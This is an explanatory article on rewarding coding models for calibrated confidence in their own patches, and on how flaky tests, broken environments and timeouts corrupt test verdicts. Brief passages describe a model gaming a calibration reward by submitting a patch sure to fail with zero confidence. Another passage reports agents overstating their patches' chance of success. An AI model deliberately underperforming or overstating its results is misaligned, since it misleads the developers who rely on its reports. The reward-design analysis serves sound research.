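# Flaky tests, broken environments and timeouts as noise in rewards for judging one's own code

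## How a coding model is rewarded for judging its own patch

A coding model is a language model that writes and repairs software. Many current ones work as agents, running commands in a copy of a project and reading the output until they submit a change. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the reward usually comes from running tests.

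Some researchers now ask the model for both the code and the probability that the code works, and base part of the reward on how well that probability agrees with the test result. Someone deciding which changes to review by hand would like "90 per cent" to mean that about nine in ten such changes are good.

### From issue to verdict

The standard tasks of this kind come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from GitHub, the code-hosting site. The issues come from 12 popular Python projects, including Django and Sympy (*SERA*, 2026). In SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, human annotators checked that each task is solvable and that its tests fit the solution. Training takes far more tasks than that, so developers produce them automatically. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the pipeline used for Alibaba's Qwen models. It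 starts from an accepted pull request (a proposed change to a project) with a linked issue, and separates the code fix from the test changes. It then restores the project to its state before the fix and builds a container, a sealed software environment that holds the project and the packages it depends on. A script in the container runs the tests and returns pass or fail.

In an invented example, a user of a date library reports that it rejects 29 February in leap years. A maintainer corrects one function and adds two tests. The correction is the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. The model receives the issue text and the old code, but not the gold patch or the hidden tests that will grade its work.

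The model now works inside the container. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes the loop for SWE-bench. The agent edits files and runs code through shell commands, seeing the output of each command before issuing the next. When it finishes, it submits a patch, which is the list of code changes it proposes. The container in that setup has no network connection, partly so that the agent cannot look up the answer.

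*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes the official grading procedure, which is a separate stage. The grading program restores the project to its state before the fix, applies the model's patch and runs the project's real test suite. The verdict v is 1 if every test in two groups passes, and 0 otherwise. *Fail-to-pass* tests, which are the two leap-year tests in the example, fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place. They check that the model's patch resolves the issue. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the gold patch, and they check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

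Written as a formula, with s = 1 for a test that passes and s = 0 for one that fails, the verdict is a product:

v = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

One failing test makes the whole product zero. If the date library has 298 pass-to-pass tests besides the two new ones, a patch that passes 299 of the 300 gets the same verdict as a patch that passes none. This strictness is justified because one failing test may be the only sign that a leap-year fix has broken time zones. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) studies a softer reward equal to the share of tests passed, which would be 0.997 for the patch that passes 299, but treats the all-or-nothing version as the conventional one. The all-or-nothing verdict is also convenient for a model that has to forecast its own success, because it is a single event with two outcomes.

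### Scoring a stated confidence

Along with the patch, the model now states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the patch is correct given everything the model can know about it. As long as the verdict is accurate, p is also the probability that v is 1.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns q and v into a penalty. Statisticians call it *proper* if stating q = p gives the lowest expected penalty for every p, and *strictly proper* if no other q does equally well. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper, including the absolute difference between q and v. For a patch with p = 0.7, the expected penalty under that rule is 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. Training on it would teach the model to claim certainty about patches that fail three times in ten.

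Squaring the distance repairs this. The result is the Brier score, (q − v)², and its expected value splits into two parts:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated probability q affects only the first part, which reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. For the patch with p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 0.7, 0.25 if it states 0.9, and 0.30 if it states 1.

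The other common choice is the log score, with a penalty of −ln q after a pass and −ln(1 − q) after a fail. Its expected value, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), has zero slope only at q = p, so it is strictly proper too. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A stated confidence of 0.99 followed by a failing verdict gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and about 4.6 under the log score. If the stated confidence is exactly 1, the log score's penalty is infinite.

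Either score would make a bad reward if it stood alone. The leftover term p(1 − p) in the Brier score is zero when p is 1, but it is also zero when p is 0, so a model could earn a perfect score by writing a patch that is sure to fail and stating a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out this weakness in earlier methods that rewarded calibration only. Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds the verdict back in:

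R = v − (q − v)²

The reward formula was written for questions with a reference answer, where v records whether the model's answer matches. For a patch, v records the test verdict instead. At q = 0.9, the reward is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if the patch passes and 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 if it fails. A more cautious q of 0.5 gives 0.75 and −0.25, which is 0.24 lower on a pass and 0.56 higher on a fail.

With the split given above, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². Two consequences make up the paper's main theorem. For any given patch, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model does best by writing the patch most likely to be correct. This second result no longer holds if the log score is used instead. An honest model whose patch has a one-in-ten chance of being correct would then expect 0.1 − 0.325 = −0.225, and it would do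 better, at zero, by submitting a patch sure to fail.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general condition under which a reward encourages both honesty and effort. A Brier term meets it if its weight is at most 1. RLCR uses a weight of exactly 1, so when the stated confidence is zero, a correct answer earns the same reward as a wrong one. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, suspected that this overlap could make learning sensitive to the mix of training data, so they also tried a weight of one third and a separate formula under which every correct answer earns more than every wrong one.

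### Training on the reward

Most of the work described here uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) to update the model based on its rewards. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and each attempt receives a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the attempt's *advantage*. It then makes the model more likely to produce the text of attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the text of attempts with a negative one, while limiting the size of each update.

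Groups are small. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports runs with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts at each, using a variant of GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts at the leap-year task come with q = 0.9, and six pass. The passes get rewards of 0.99 each, the two failures get −0.81, and the average is 0.54. After division by the standard deviation of 0.78, each pass has an advantage of about 0.58 and each failure one of about −1.73. A single verdict thus strongly affects that attempt's advantage, and it also moves the average against which the program measures the other seven.

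Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, once with the plain correctness reward and once with RLCR. One training set held 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which ask the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would have real uncertainty to report. The other set held 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero.

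| Evaluation | Accuracy, plain reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, plain reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other question sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

RLCR improves calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the model's ECE was 0.40 before any training. The plain reward made it worse, while RLCR reduced it to 0.21. That is still a large error for anyone who wants to act on the model's confidence estimates, and the researchers themselves say the error outside the training domain often remains high.

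A model can get a perfect ECE by always stating its average success rate, even though this doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On HotpotQA, the AUROC rose from 0.50 with the plain reward to 0.69 with RLCR.

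### From answers to agents

Coding agents with no confidence training have plenty of room to improve at judging their own patches. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated its chance of success. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of patches succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates also barely distinguished patches that would pass from those that would fail, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58.

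Training can reduce such gaps in agents, at least in other domains. Xuan and colleagues trained models that answer questions using a search engine, and cut ECE by up to 68% relative to their baselines. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent that plays a text-based household game over many steps. The agent gives a confidence at each step, and the reward compares it with the final outcome of the episode, much as a coding agent's confidence would have to be compared with a later verdict on its patch. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but some of a drop like that can come from the agent learning its average success rate, and each version of the live training ran only once. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence could distinguish the games it would lose, but it was much less able to distinguish winning from losing attempts at the same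 game. The second skill matters more for patches, because a developer with several candidate patches for one issue already knows how hard the issue is.

There is less evidence for code. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on programming and mathematics problems and found that confidence written as a number clusters on a few values, which correct and incorrect solutions share, even under RLCR. It instead reads confidence from the relative probability that the model assigns to two reserved symbols. *V1* (2026) describes a model that learns to write programs and, from the same attempts, to score pairs of its own solutions against each other. Neither experiment trained a model to resolve issues in whole repositories. Success on such tasks seems predictable from outside the model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.775 to 0.846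 on SWE-bench Verified for a method that needs no training, and 0.595 to 0.806 for a trained predictor that uses features of the patch such as its size and the number of files it touches.

### The assumption underneath

Everything so far assumes that the verdict v equals correctness c, which is whether the patch does what the task asks. But the RLCR theorem concerns the probability of whatever event the grading program records. A model that maximises the reward will forecast that event, which is the patch's correctness only if v = c.

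Researchers who study confidence usually accept test results as the measure of whether a patch is correct. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which compares models' ratings of their own patches with test results, uses the outcome of the official SWE-bench suite as "ground-truth correctness". Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, chose coding benchmarks because unit tests offer "objective, deterministic ground-truth verification". That is a fair reason to prefer tests to another language model's opinion. But a correct patch can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, and Mammen and colleagues had to exclude some such cases. According to their appendix, they dropped 19 database tasks with faulty reference solutions, and also the Python tasks on which the test program itself threw errors, because keeping them would have penalised correct work.

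## When a failed test says nothing about the code

Suppose the leap-year patch is right, but the grading machine loses its network connection during the test run. One of the 298 pass-to-pass tests needs to download a time-zone file, so it fails, and that single failure makes the verdict zero. A model that stated a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of −0.81 instead of 0.99.

A *spurious failure* is a failing verdict on a correct patch, caused by something other than the patch or the content of the tests. A correct patch's failure is spurious if the same patch can pass the same tests when graded again in the intended environment. That environment consists of the packages, machine resources and outside access specified in the task, or that a competent developer would infer from the project. The *spurious-failure rate* f is the probability that a correct patch receives such a failure.

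Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, came close to carrying out this test on real patches. They took patches that the official grading of SWE-bench Pro had accepted and graded each one three times with the network cut off and three times with the patch's own dependencies supplied. They counted a failure as a confirmed loss only if the patch failed all three runs with the network cut off and passed all three with its dependencies supplied, and the logs of the failed runs showed a network error.

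### What goes into a verdict

A verdict depends on the patch x, the tests T, the environment E and the accidents of a particular run, such as which of two processes finishes first. Writing ω for those accidents and G for the grading program gives

v = G(x, T, E, ω)

Correctness c depends only on the patch and the task. T is what the tests require of a patch. E and ω together are the conditions of the run. According to Ding and colleagues, these conditions include the container image, the program that fetches dependencies, the network, and the limits on CPU, memory and time.

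A correct patch is sure to pass the developers' tests only if those tests demand nothing beyond the task and the conditions of the run don't cause a failure. *SWE-ABS (2026)*, a method for strengthening benchmark tests, nevertheless starts from the common view that a correct patch must pass the tests, even though a passing patch may still be wrong.

Test conditions can also turn failures into passes. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) audited a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to change a database. The benchmark's reward function loads the reference solution into that database to compute the right answer, and never restores the original contents. Chen's own program read the database afterwards, so it was often grading the reference solution instead of the agent's work. It recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 episodes. When Chen replayed the agents' actions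 on a clean database and applied the same criteria, 2,883 passed.

Correctness is much harder to observe than a verdict. The research organisation METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for three SWE-bench projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem, but others only had poor style, which doesn't count as incorrect here. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had adopted, so expert review is a noisy measure of c too.

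### Two distinctions

An intermittent failure comes and goes between runs, while a persistent one recurs in every run of the same setup. Separately, a failure may hit every patch for a task or only some correct patches. Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of spurious failure:

| | Same for every patch | Dependent on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Intermittent** | A flaky test sometimes fails, even on the gold patch | A correct patch that runs slower than the gold patch times out when the machine is busy |
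| **Persistent** | A fault in the test setup stops the tests from starting | A correct patch needs a package version that the image lacks and the gold patch doesn't use |

Grading the same patch repeatedly reveals intermittent failures, and grading the gold patch reveals failures that affect every patch. Neither check catches a persistent failure that occurs only with certain patches.

*Large Language Monkeys (2024)* reports grading the same solutions repeatedly on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. On 34 tasks, at least one solution passed in some runs and failed in others. The gold patch did the same on 30 of them, which puts those tasks in the upper left cell. The other four may belong in the upper right, although the gold patch might also have failed on them with a few more runs.

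A persistent fault that affects every patch can make a task look hard. *Beyond Final Code (2025)*, an analysis of errors by eight coding agents, identified three SWE-bench tasks, all from the astronomy library Astropy, on which all eight failed for the same reason. Two of the tasks broke during test setup or collection. On the third, every agent's patch passed all the tests, but the platform still marked it as unresolved.

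Whether a failure counts as intermittent depends on how much of the setup stays fixed. In *Understanding Flaky Tests*, Eck, Palomba and colleagues (2019) asked 21 Mozilla developers to classify 200 flaky tests they had fixed. Some of those tests failed only on particular platforms. Such a test fails every time on an affected machine, but it seems to fail at random if a cloud service assigns each run to whichever machine is free.

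### Tests that ask for the wrong thing

A test that is too strict also fails correct patches, and *The Verification Horizon* uses "false negative" for any correct solution that fails the tests, whatever the cause. The cause still matters because a second run or a better machine can fix a spurious failure, but a test with the wrong requirements will reject the patch wherever it runs.

The error log doesn't always show which fault has occurred. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram tool to read type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. If a correct patch gives its function another name, the test file fails with an import error before any test runs. The error looks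 like one caused by a missing package, but changing the environment wouldn't fix it, because the test file imports that exact name.

Other tests check more than the task describes. One task from Sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, describes a single bug, but its tests check all three bugs that the original pull request fixed. Tests that are too weak produce the opposite error. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks (2025)* describes a task from the plotting library Seaborn, on fitting curves to data with missing values, in which an incorrect patch passed because the tests covered too little.

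A large share of a benchmark's tasks can have faulty content. In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected the flagged tasks, ran tests and reported to a researcher, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were judged broken. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

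Most of the problems fell into four categories: overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements, tests that cover too little, and misleading prompts. All four are flaws in the prompts or tests themselves, rather than problems with flaky runs, broken containers or time limits.

The 30% is the share of tasks that are broken, not the rate of spurious failures or the share of correct patches that fail. A broken task can still produce passes. OpenAI reports a pass rate of 80.3% for frontier models on the same 731 tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score must come from broken ones. One possible cause is tests that cover too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

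The audit can't show that spurious failures are rare, either. The engineers judged each task from its description, tests and gold patch, which would seldom reveal a test that fails one run in 50. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's developers had also screened for such faults before release, with engineers building the environments by hand and people checking the tests for flakiness. An audit of tasks screened this way should find mostly faults in the tasks' content.

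### Grading one patch twice, or making two attempts

Coding agents give different results from one attempt to the next, which is easily confused with noise in grading. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory give the same output every time.

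Results differ between attempts mostly because the agent writes a different patch. In one case, two attempts at a Django task began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file, and the other searched a whole directory. The first put a new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, while the second fixed the issue. The tests correctly failed the first patch and passed the second.

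For a single task, the total variation splits neatly. Let π be the probability that a particular patch passes when graded. Then

Var(v) = Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)]

The term Var(π) comes from differences between the agent's patches. The term E[π(1 − π)] comes from the same patch getting different results on different runs, and it is zero if every patch always passes or always fails. Suppose an agent writes a correct patch 60% of the time, correct patches pass 95% of the time and incorrect ones never pass. Differences between patches then contribute 0.217 to the variance, and inconsistent grading contributes 0.029, about 12% of the total.

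A model can inspect its own patch but can't foresee a dropped connection, so a good confidence estimate should follow the differences between patches. The 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found don't measure f, because they graded a new patch each time and the figures include both differences between patches and noise in grading. To isolate the noise in grading, Ding and colleagues held the patches fixed in a second study, with 1,929 selected evaluations from the archive of a coding agent that rewrites itself. In 23 cases, or 1.2%, the archived verdict differed from all six new ones on the original test machine. The patches could have been right or wrong, so the 1.2% isn't an estimate of f either.

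### Hard cases

Suppose a patch adds a second thread to the date library and introduces a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the order in which the threads run. The patch fails one grading run in five. It causes these failures itself, although they look like those of a flaky test. Code that breaks one time in five doesn't do what the task asks, so c = 0 and the failing verdict is accurate. The other four runs pass by accident, so for this patch the *spurious-pass rate* g, the probability that an incorrect patch passes by accident of the run, is 0.8.

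Calling the test flaky would hide the patch's possible role in the failure. *FlakiMe (2019)*, which presents a tool for studying flakiness under controlled conditions, treats flakiness as a property of the test and the tested system together, so a patch can make a stable test flaky. Repeated runs of the gold patch help locate the cause. If the test failed one time in five regardless of the patch, the gold patch would pass 20 times in a row with a probability of only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

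The race may also have been in the repository all along. Suppose an old bug in the time-zone code makes a sound test fail one run in 50, and the leap-year patch doesn't change that code. The patch is correct and a rerun will probably pass, so the failure is spurious when judging the patch, but it is still evidence of a real bug. The Mozilla developers attributed 61 of their cases to concurrency, and 34% of those required looking at the production code instead of the test. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures (2023)* describes an analysis of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, in which flaky tests revealed more than a third of all regression faults (bugs that a change introduces into working code). A developer who deletes every flaky test will therefore lose some real warnings. But if the leap-year patch calls the old code so often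 that the failure rate rises from one in 50 to one in five, the patch is a cause of the failure, and the failure is no longer spurious.

A correct but slow patch is harder to classify. Suppose it needs 70 minutes for a test suite and the grading program stops after 60. If the task states the limit, the patch has missed a requirement and the failure is genuine. If the task doesn't mention a limit and a maintainer would accept the extra ten minutes, the limit is only a condition of the run and the failure is spurious. A patch that needs three days violates a requirement that any developer would infer. Some benchmarks exist to measure speed, including the three examined in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents? (2026)*, and on these a slow patch is wrong. Timing noise from the machine can still distort the result. On SWE-Perf, one of the three, many gold patches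 change the running time so little that a small disturbance could hide the improvement.

The same rule covers a patch that needs a package version missing from the image. If the task forbids new packages, the patch is at fault. If developers on the project may normally add them, the failure is spurious. Ding and colleagues found examples in Flipt, a Go project. Patches from three models each added a version of a small library that the gold patch didn't use. The official grading program, which downloads missing libraries, had accepted all three patches. When the researchers allowed only the libraries that the gold patch needs, all three failed every run, and they passed again once their own libraries were available. Six of 15 accepted patches behaved this way across a set of tasks, but the researchers picked those tasks because this problem was likely, so the proportion can't be used to estimate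 how common the problem is.

Finally, a wrong patch may fail only because the network was down. With the network restored, it would pass because the tests are too weak to catch the mistake. The failure still isn't spurious, because the patch is incorrect and the verdict v = 0 matches c = 0 by luck. A developer who sees only the network error can't tell this patch from a correct one, and should treat the run as inconclusive, meaning it gave no evidence for or against the patch.

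### The choice of environment

All of this relies on an "intended environment", which somebody has to choose. SWE-bench Pro's evaluator offers an offline mode, but its maintainers' latest protocol keeps the network on because some Go tasks fetch libraries during testing. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports experiments in which the infrastructure configuration alone moved scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models. A developer who chooses the environment after seeing the results could dismiss any embarrassing failure as spurious.

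The objection is right that the environment is a choice, but so is the content of the tests, and tests can still be wrong. Chen argues that a change of apparatus can legitimately change what an agent does, and that the error is to attribute the difference to the agent while claiming that the apparatus stayed the same. Grading offline is therefore acceptable if the task description states that the patch must work offline. A grading machine that loses a connection it was supposed to have is still faulty. No sensible choice of environment justifies failing patches that passed every test, as happened on the Astropy task.

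Specifying the environment in writing before grading, applying it to every patch, and checking it prevents graders from making excuses after the fact. Ding and colleagues registered their protocol in advance and used a task only if the gold patch passed all three runs and an empty patch failed all three. This check rules out environments where nothing can pass or everything does. It missed the Flipt failures because the gold patch didn't need the missing libraries. The written specification therefore has to cover patches that add a dependency or run longer than the gold patch. Otherwise, two careful developers may still disagree about whether a failure was spurious.

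## Causes and frequency of flaky and order-dependent tests

Even a grading machine that exactly matches its specification can fail a correct patch, because some tests give different results on the same code. A test's result can depend on the clock, a random number, a server's reply or a file that an earlier test left on the disk. A test is flaky if its result changes between runs because one of these inputs changed.

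Parry (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Flaky Software Test Cases*, sorts the causes of flaky tests into three families: those inside a single test, those that come from other tests in the suite, and those outside the test's control, such as a slow web server. Most of the categories within these families come from Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*. They searched the history of Apache Software Foundation projects for "intermit" and "flak", and studied 201 commits (saved code changes) that seemed to repair a flaky test. They identified the cause in 161 of them.

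### Causes, one by one

The largest group, with 74 of the 161 fixes, is *asynchronous waiting*. The test starts some work in the background and checks the result before the work has finished. An example from HBase, a distributed database, comes down to three steps:

```
start the server
sleep for 2 seconds
check that the server is online
```

The server usually answers within two seconds. If a busy machine delays the answer beyond that, the check fails. HBase's developers replaced the pause with a call that waits for the answer, and set a limit of three minutes for the whole test. In 20 of the 74 fixes, developers only added or lengthened a pause, and Luo and colleagues judged that all 20 made failures rarer but still possible.

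*Concurrency* accounts for another 32 fixes. Here two threads interfere with each other. In Hive, a data-warehouse system, one thread looped over a table of settings that other threads could change:

```
thread 1:  for each entry in settings: copy the entry
thread 2:  add an entry to settings
```

If thread 2 acts while thread 1 is inside the loop, Java stops the loop with an error and the test fails. The bug was in Hive's own code, as it was in ten of the 32 cases. The developers added a lock so that no other thread could interrupt the copying.

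*Randomness* is easier to see. Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, found this check in a library for card and dice games:

```
old_top = deck.top
deck.shuffle()
check that deck.top != old_top
```

Random values can make a test flaky. One of the Apache tests failed only when a random byte was 0, which happens once in 256 draws if every value is equally likely. Some tools also choose test inputs at random. Hypothesis, one such tool for Python, can find a bug in one run and miss it in the next, so a wrong patch may pass by luck, which raises the spurious-pass rate g.

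Tests that read the *time* can fail at particular moments. Gruber and colleagues describe a test for a job scheduler:

```
job = run every 5 minutes
check that job.next_run is at least 1 second from now
```

The test fails during the last second of each five-minute interval, or about one run in 300 if runs start at random moments. Dates can cause longer-lasting failures. Suppose a test in the leap-year library takes today's date and adds one to the year. It passes every day except 29 February, when the result is a date that doesn't exist. Every run fails that day, so rerunning the test an hour later won't help.

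*Unordered collections* cause trouble when a test's author relies on an order that the language doesn't promise. Since version 3.3, Python by default has used a new random seed each time it starts to compute the hash values that determine the order of a set of strings. This check therefore passes in some runs and fails in others:

```
check that list({"Jan", "Feb"}) == ["Jan", "Feb"]
```

In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) studied SAP HANA, the database behind SAP's business software, and often found tests that compared rows in a fixed order although the query had no `ORDER BY` clause to guarantee one. Rust's standard library randomizes the order of its hash tables, which exposes tests that assume a fixed order, according to *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (Schroeder, Phan and Chen, 2025).

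*Floating-point* arithmetic rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the last digit:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the numbers, so a test that expects a sum of exactly 0.6 will sometimes fail if the program adds numbers from several threads as they arrive. This cause is rare, accounting for three of the 161 Apache fixes. It can also occur in Python when threads finish in varying order, although Gruber and colleagues rule it out because Python's floating-point arithmetic is deterministic. That determinism guarantees the same sum only when the operations run in the same order.

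The last common cause is the *network*. One Python library turns addresses into coordinates by asking online services, and its test failed when a service took more than ten seconds to reply:

```
place = look_up(address, timeout = 10 seconds)
check that place.ok
```

Six of the ten network cases in the Apache sample involved remote connections. The other four came from poor handling of sockets on the local machine, so network flakiness can occur even on a machine with no outside connection.

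These causes overlap. Gruber and colleagues discuss a test that expects the files `a.txt` and `b.txt` in that order, although the operating system may list either one first. They classified it under unordered collections, but say it could equally count as a file-system problem or an overly strict check. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies therefore means little.

### Why the studies disagree

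Studies differ much more on order dependence, which makes up 12% of the Apache fixes and 59% of the flaky tests that Gruber and colleagues found in Python. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript*, Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed (2022) classified 358 commits from popular projects, and order dependence isn't among their nine named causes.

| Study | Cases classified | Async waiting | Concurrency | Order dependence | Network |
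|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, Apache, mostly Java | 161 fixes | 45% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| Hashemi and colleagues (2022), JavaScript | 358 fixes | 20% | 21% | not listed | 13% |
| Schroeder and colleagues, Rust | 53 fixed tests | 34% | 25% | not listed | 9% |
| Berndt and colleagues, SAP HANA | 559 fixed reports | 9% | 23% | 8% | 1% |
| Gruber and colleagues, Python | 7,571 flaky tests | under 1% | under 1% | 59% | about 5% |

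In the Python row, every figure except the 59% is a rough estimate from a sample of 100 tests. Another 28% of the Python tests were flaky because of the machines that ran them, for instance when a package failed to install.

Much of the gap comes from how researchers found the tests. The first four studies started from problems that developers had noticed and fixed. Developers usually run their tests in the same order, so they don't notice a test that fails only in another order. Gruber and colleagues ran each project's tests 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random orders. The 4,461 tests they called order-dependent were stable in the fixed order and flaky in the random ones, so the fixed-order runs alone would not have revealed them.

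In *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript*, Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2025) searched for order dependence by reordering tests rather than relying on reports of it. They took 81 projects with 6,398 tests, all of which passed in the default order, and tried up to ten new orders at each of three levels. They found 55 order-dependent tests in ten projects.

The results also depend on what each study counts. If one test leaves bad data behind and breaks 50 others, Gruber and colleagues would count 50 flaky tests, while a study of commits might count the one fix that cleaned up the data.

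The rest of the difference comes from the software. HBase, ActiveMQ and Hadoop, which supplied 72 of the 201 Apache commits, coordinate many servers or threads. The Python packages are mostly small, with a median of three tests and 682 lines of code. Among the 100 sampled Python tests whose flakiness came from neither test order nor infrastructure, 42 depended on the network and 37 on random numbers, but only three on asynchronous waiting. In the JavaScript commits, 18% of the cases failed only on a particular operating system. Much of that figure probably comes from Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on many operating systems, which supplied 467 of the 735 commits in the initial search.

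The mix of causes can differ even within one product. In SAP HANA, concurrency was the cause in 39% of the reports about unit tests, which check small pieces of C++ code, but in only 19% of those about system tests, which send queries to a running database. Three language models assigned these causes by majority vote, and their agreement with human labels was good but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 1 is full agreement). The gap is probably too wide for labelling errors to explain.

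The Python study is the closest match in language for grading patches to Python projects. But its 59% figure would mislead anyone who runs the tests in a fixed order, because most order-dependent tests will then give the same result every time. These tests become a problem when the order changes.

### Polluters, victims and brittle tests

In a well-built test suite, no test affects another, and any order gives the same results. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically revisiting the test independence assumption*, examined how far real suites live up to this. Three tests that share one global variable are enough to break the rule. Suppose the date library prints calendars, and `header()` lists the days of the week starting from `week_start`:

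```
week_start = "Monday"              # shared by all three tests

test_default:
    check that header()[0] == "Monday"

test_change:
    week_start = "Sunday"
    check that header()[0] == "Sunday"

test_layout:
    check that header()[0] == "Sunday"
```

Run from top to bottom, all three pass. The other five orders all produce at least one failure:

| Order | `test_default` | `test_change` | `test_layout` |
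|---|---|---|---|
| default, change, layout | pass | pass | pass |
| default, layout, change | pass | pass | **fail** |
| change, default, layout | **fail** | pass | pass |
| change, layout, default | **fail** | pass | pass |
| layout, default, change | pass | pass | **fail** |
| layout, change, default | **fail** | pass | **fail** |

Researchers call `test_default` a *victim* because it passes alone but fails after a *polluter*, a test that leaves the shared state in the wrong condition. `test_layout` is *brittle* because it fails alone and passes only after a *state-setter* has prepared the state. Here `test_change` is both the polluter and the state-setter. If a developer made it restore "Monday" at the end, `test_default` would pass in every order, but `test_layout` would fail in every order. Having each test set the value it needs fixes both. Developers repaired 14 of the 19 order-dependent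 tests in the Apache sample by setting up or cleaning the shared state.

Victims are much more common than brittle tests. When Gruber and colleagues ran their order-dependent tests one at a time, 3,168 were victims and 738 were brittle (they couldn't analyse the other 555). Tests can also share state outside the program, such as a file or a network port, as they did in ten of the 19 Apache cases. In the JavaScript projects, 13 of the 55 tests shared files and 42 shared the state of a mock, which is a test's stand-in for a real component.

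Running tests in random orders is a good way to expose pairs in which one test (the polluter) makes a later one (the victim) fail. A random order puts a given polluter before its victim half the time, so ten random orders will all miss the pair only about once in 1,000 tries. Most order-dependent tests seem to involve just such a pair, since a study that Parry summarises found that 76% of them depended on only one other test. Random orders miss more pairs in real suites than this calculation suggests, partly because a third test may reset the state between the polluter and the victim.

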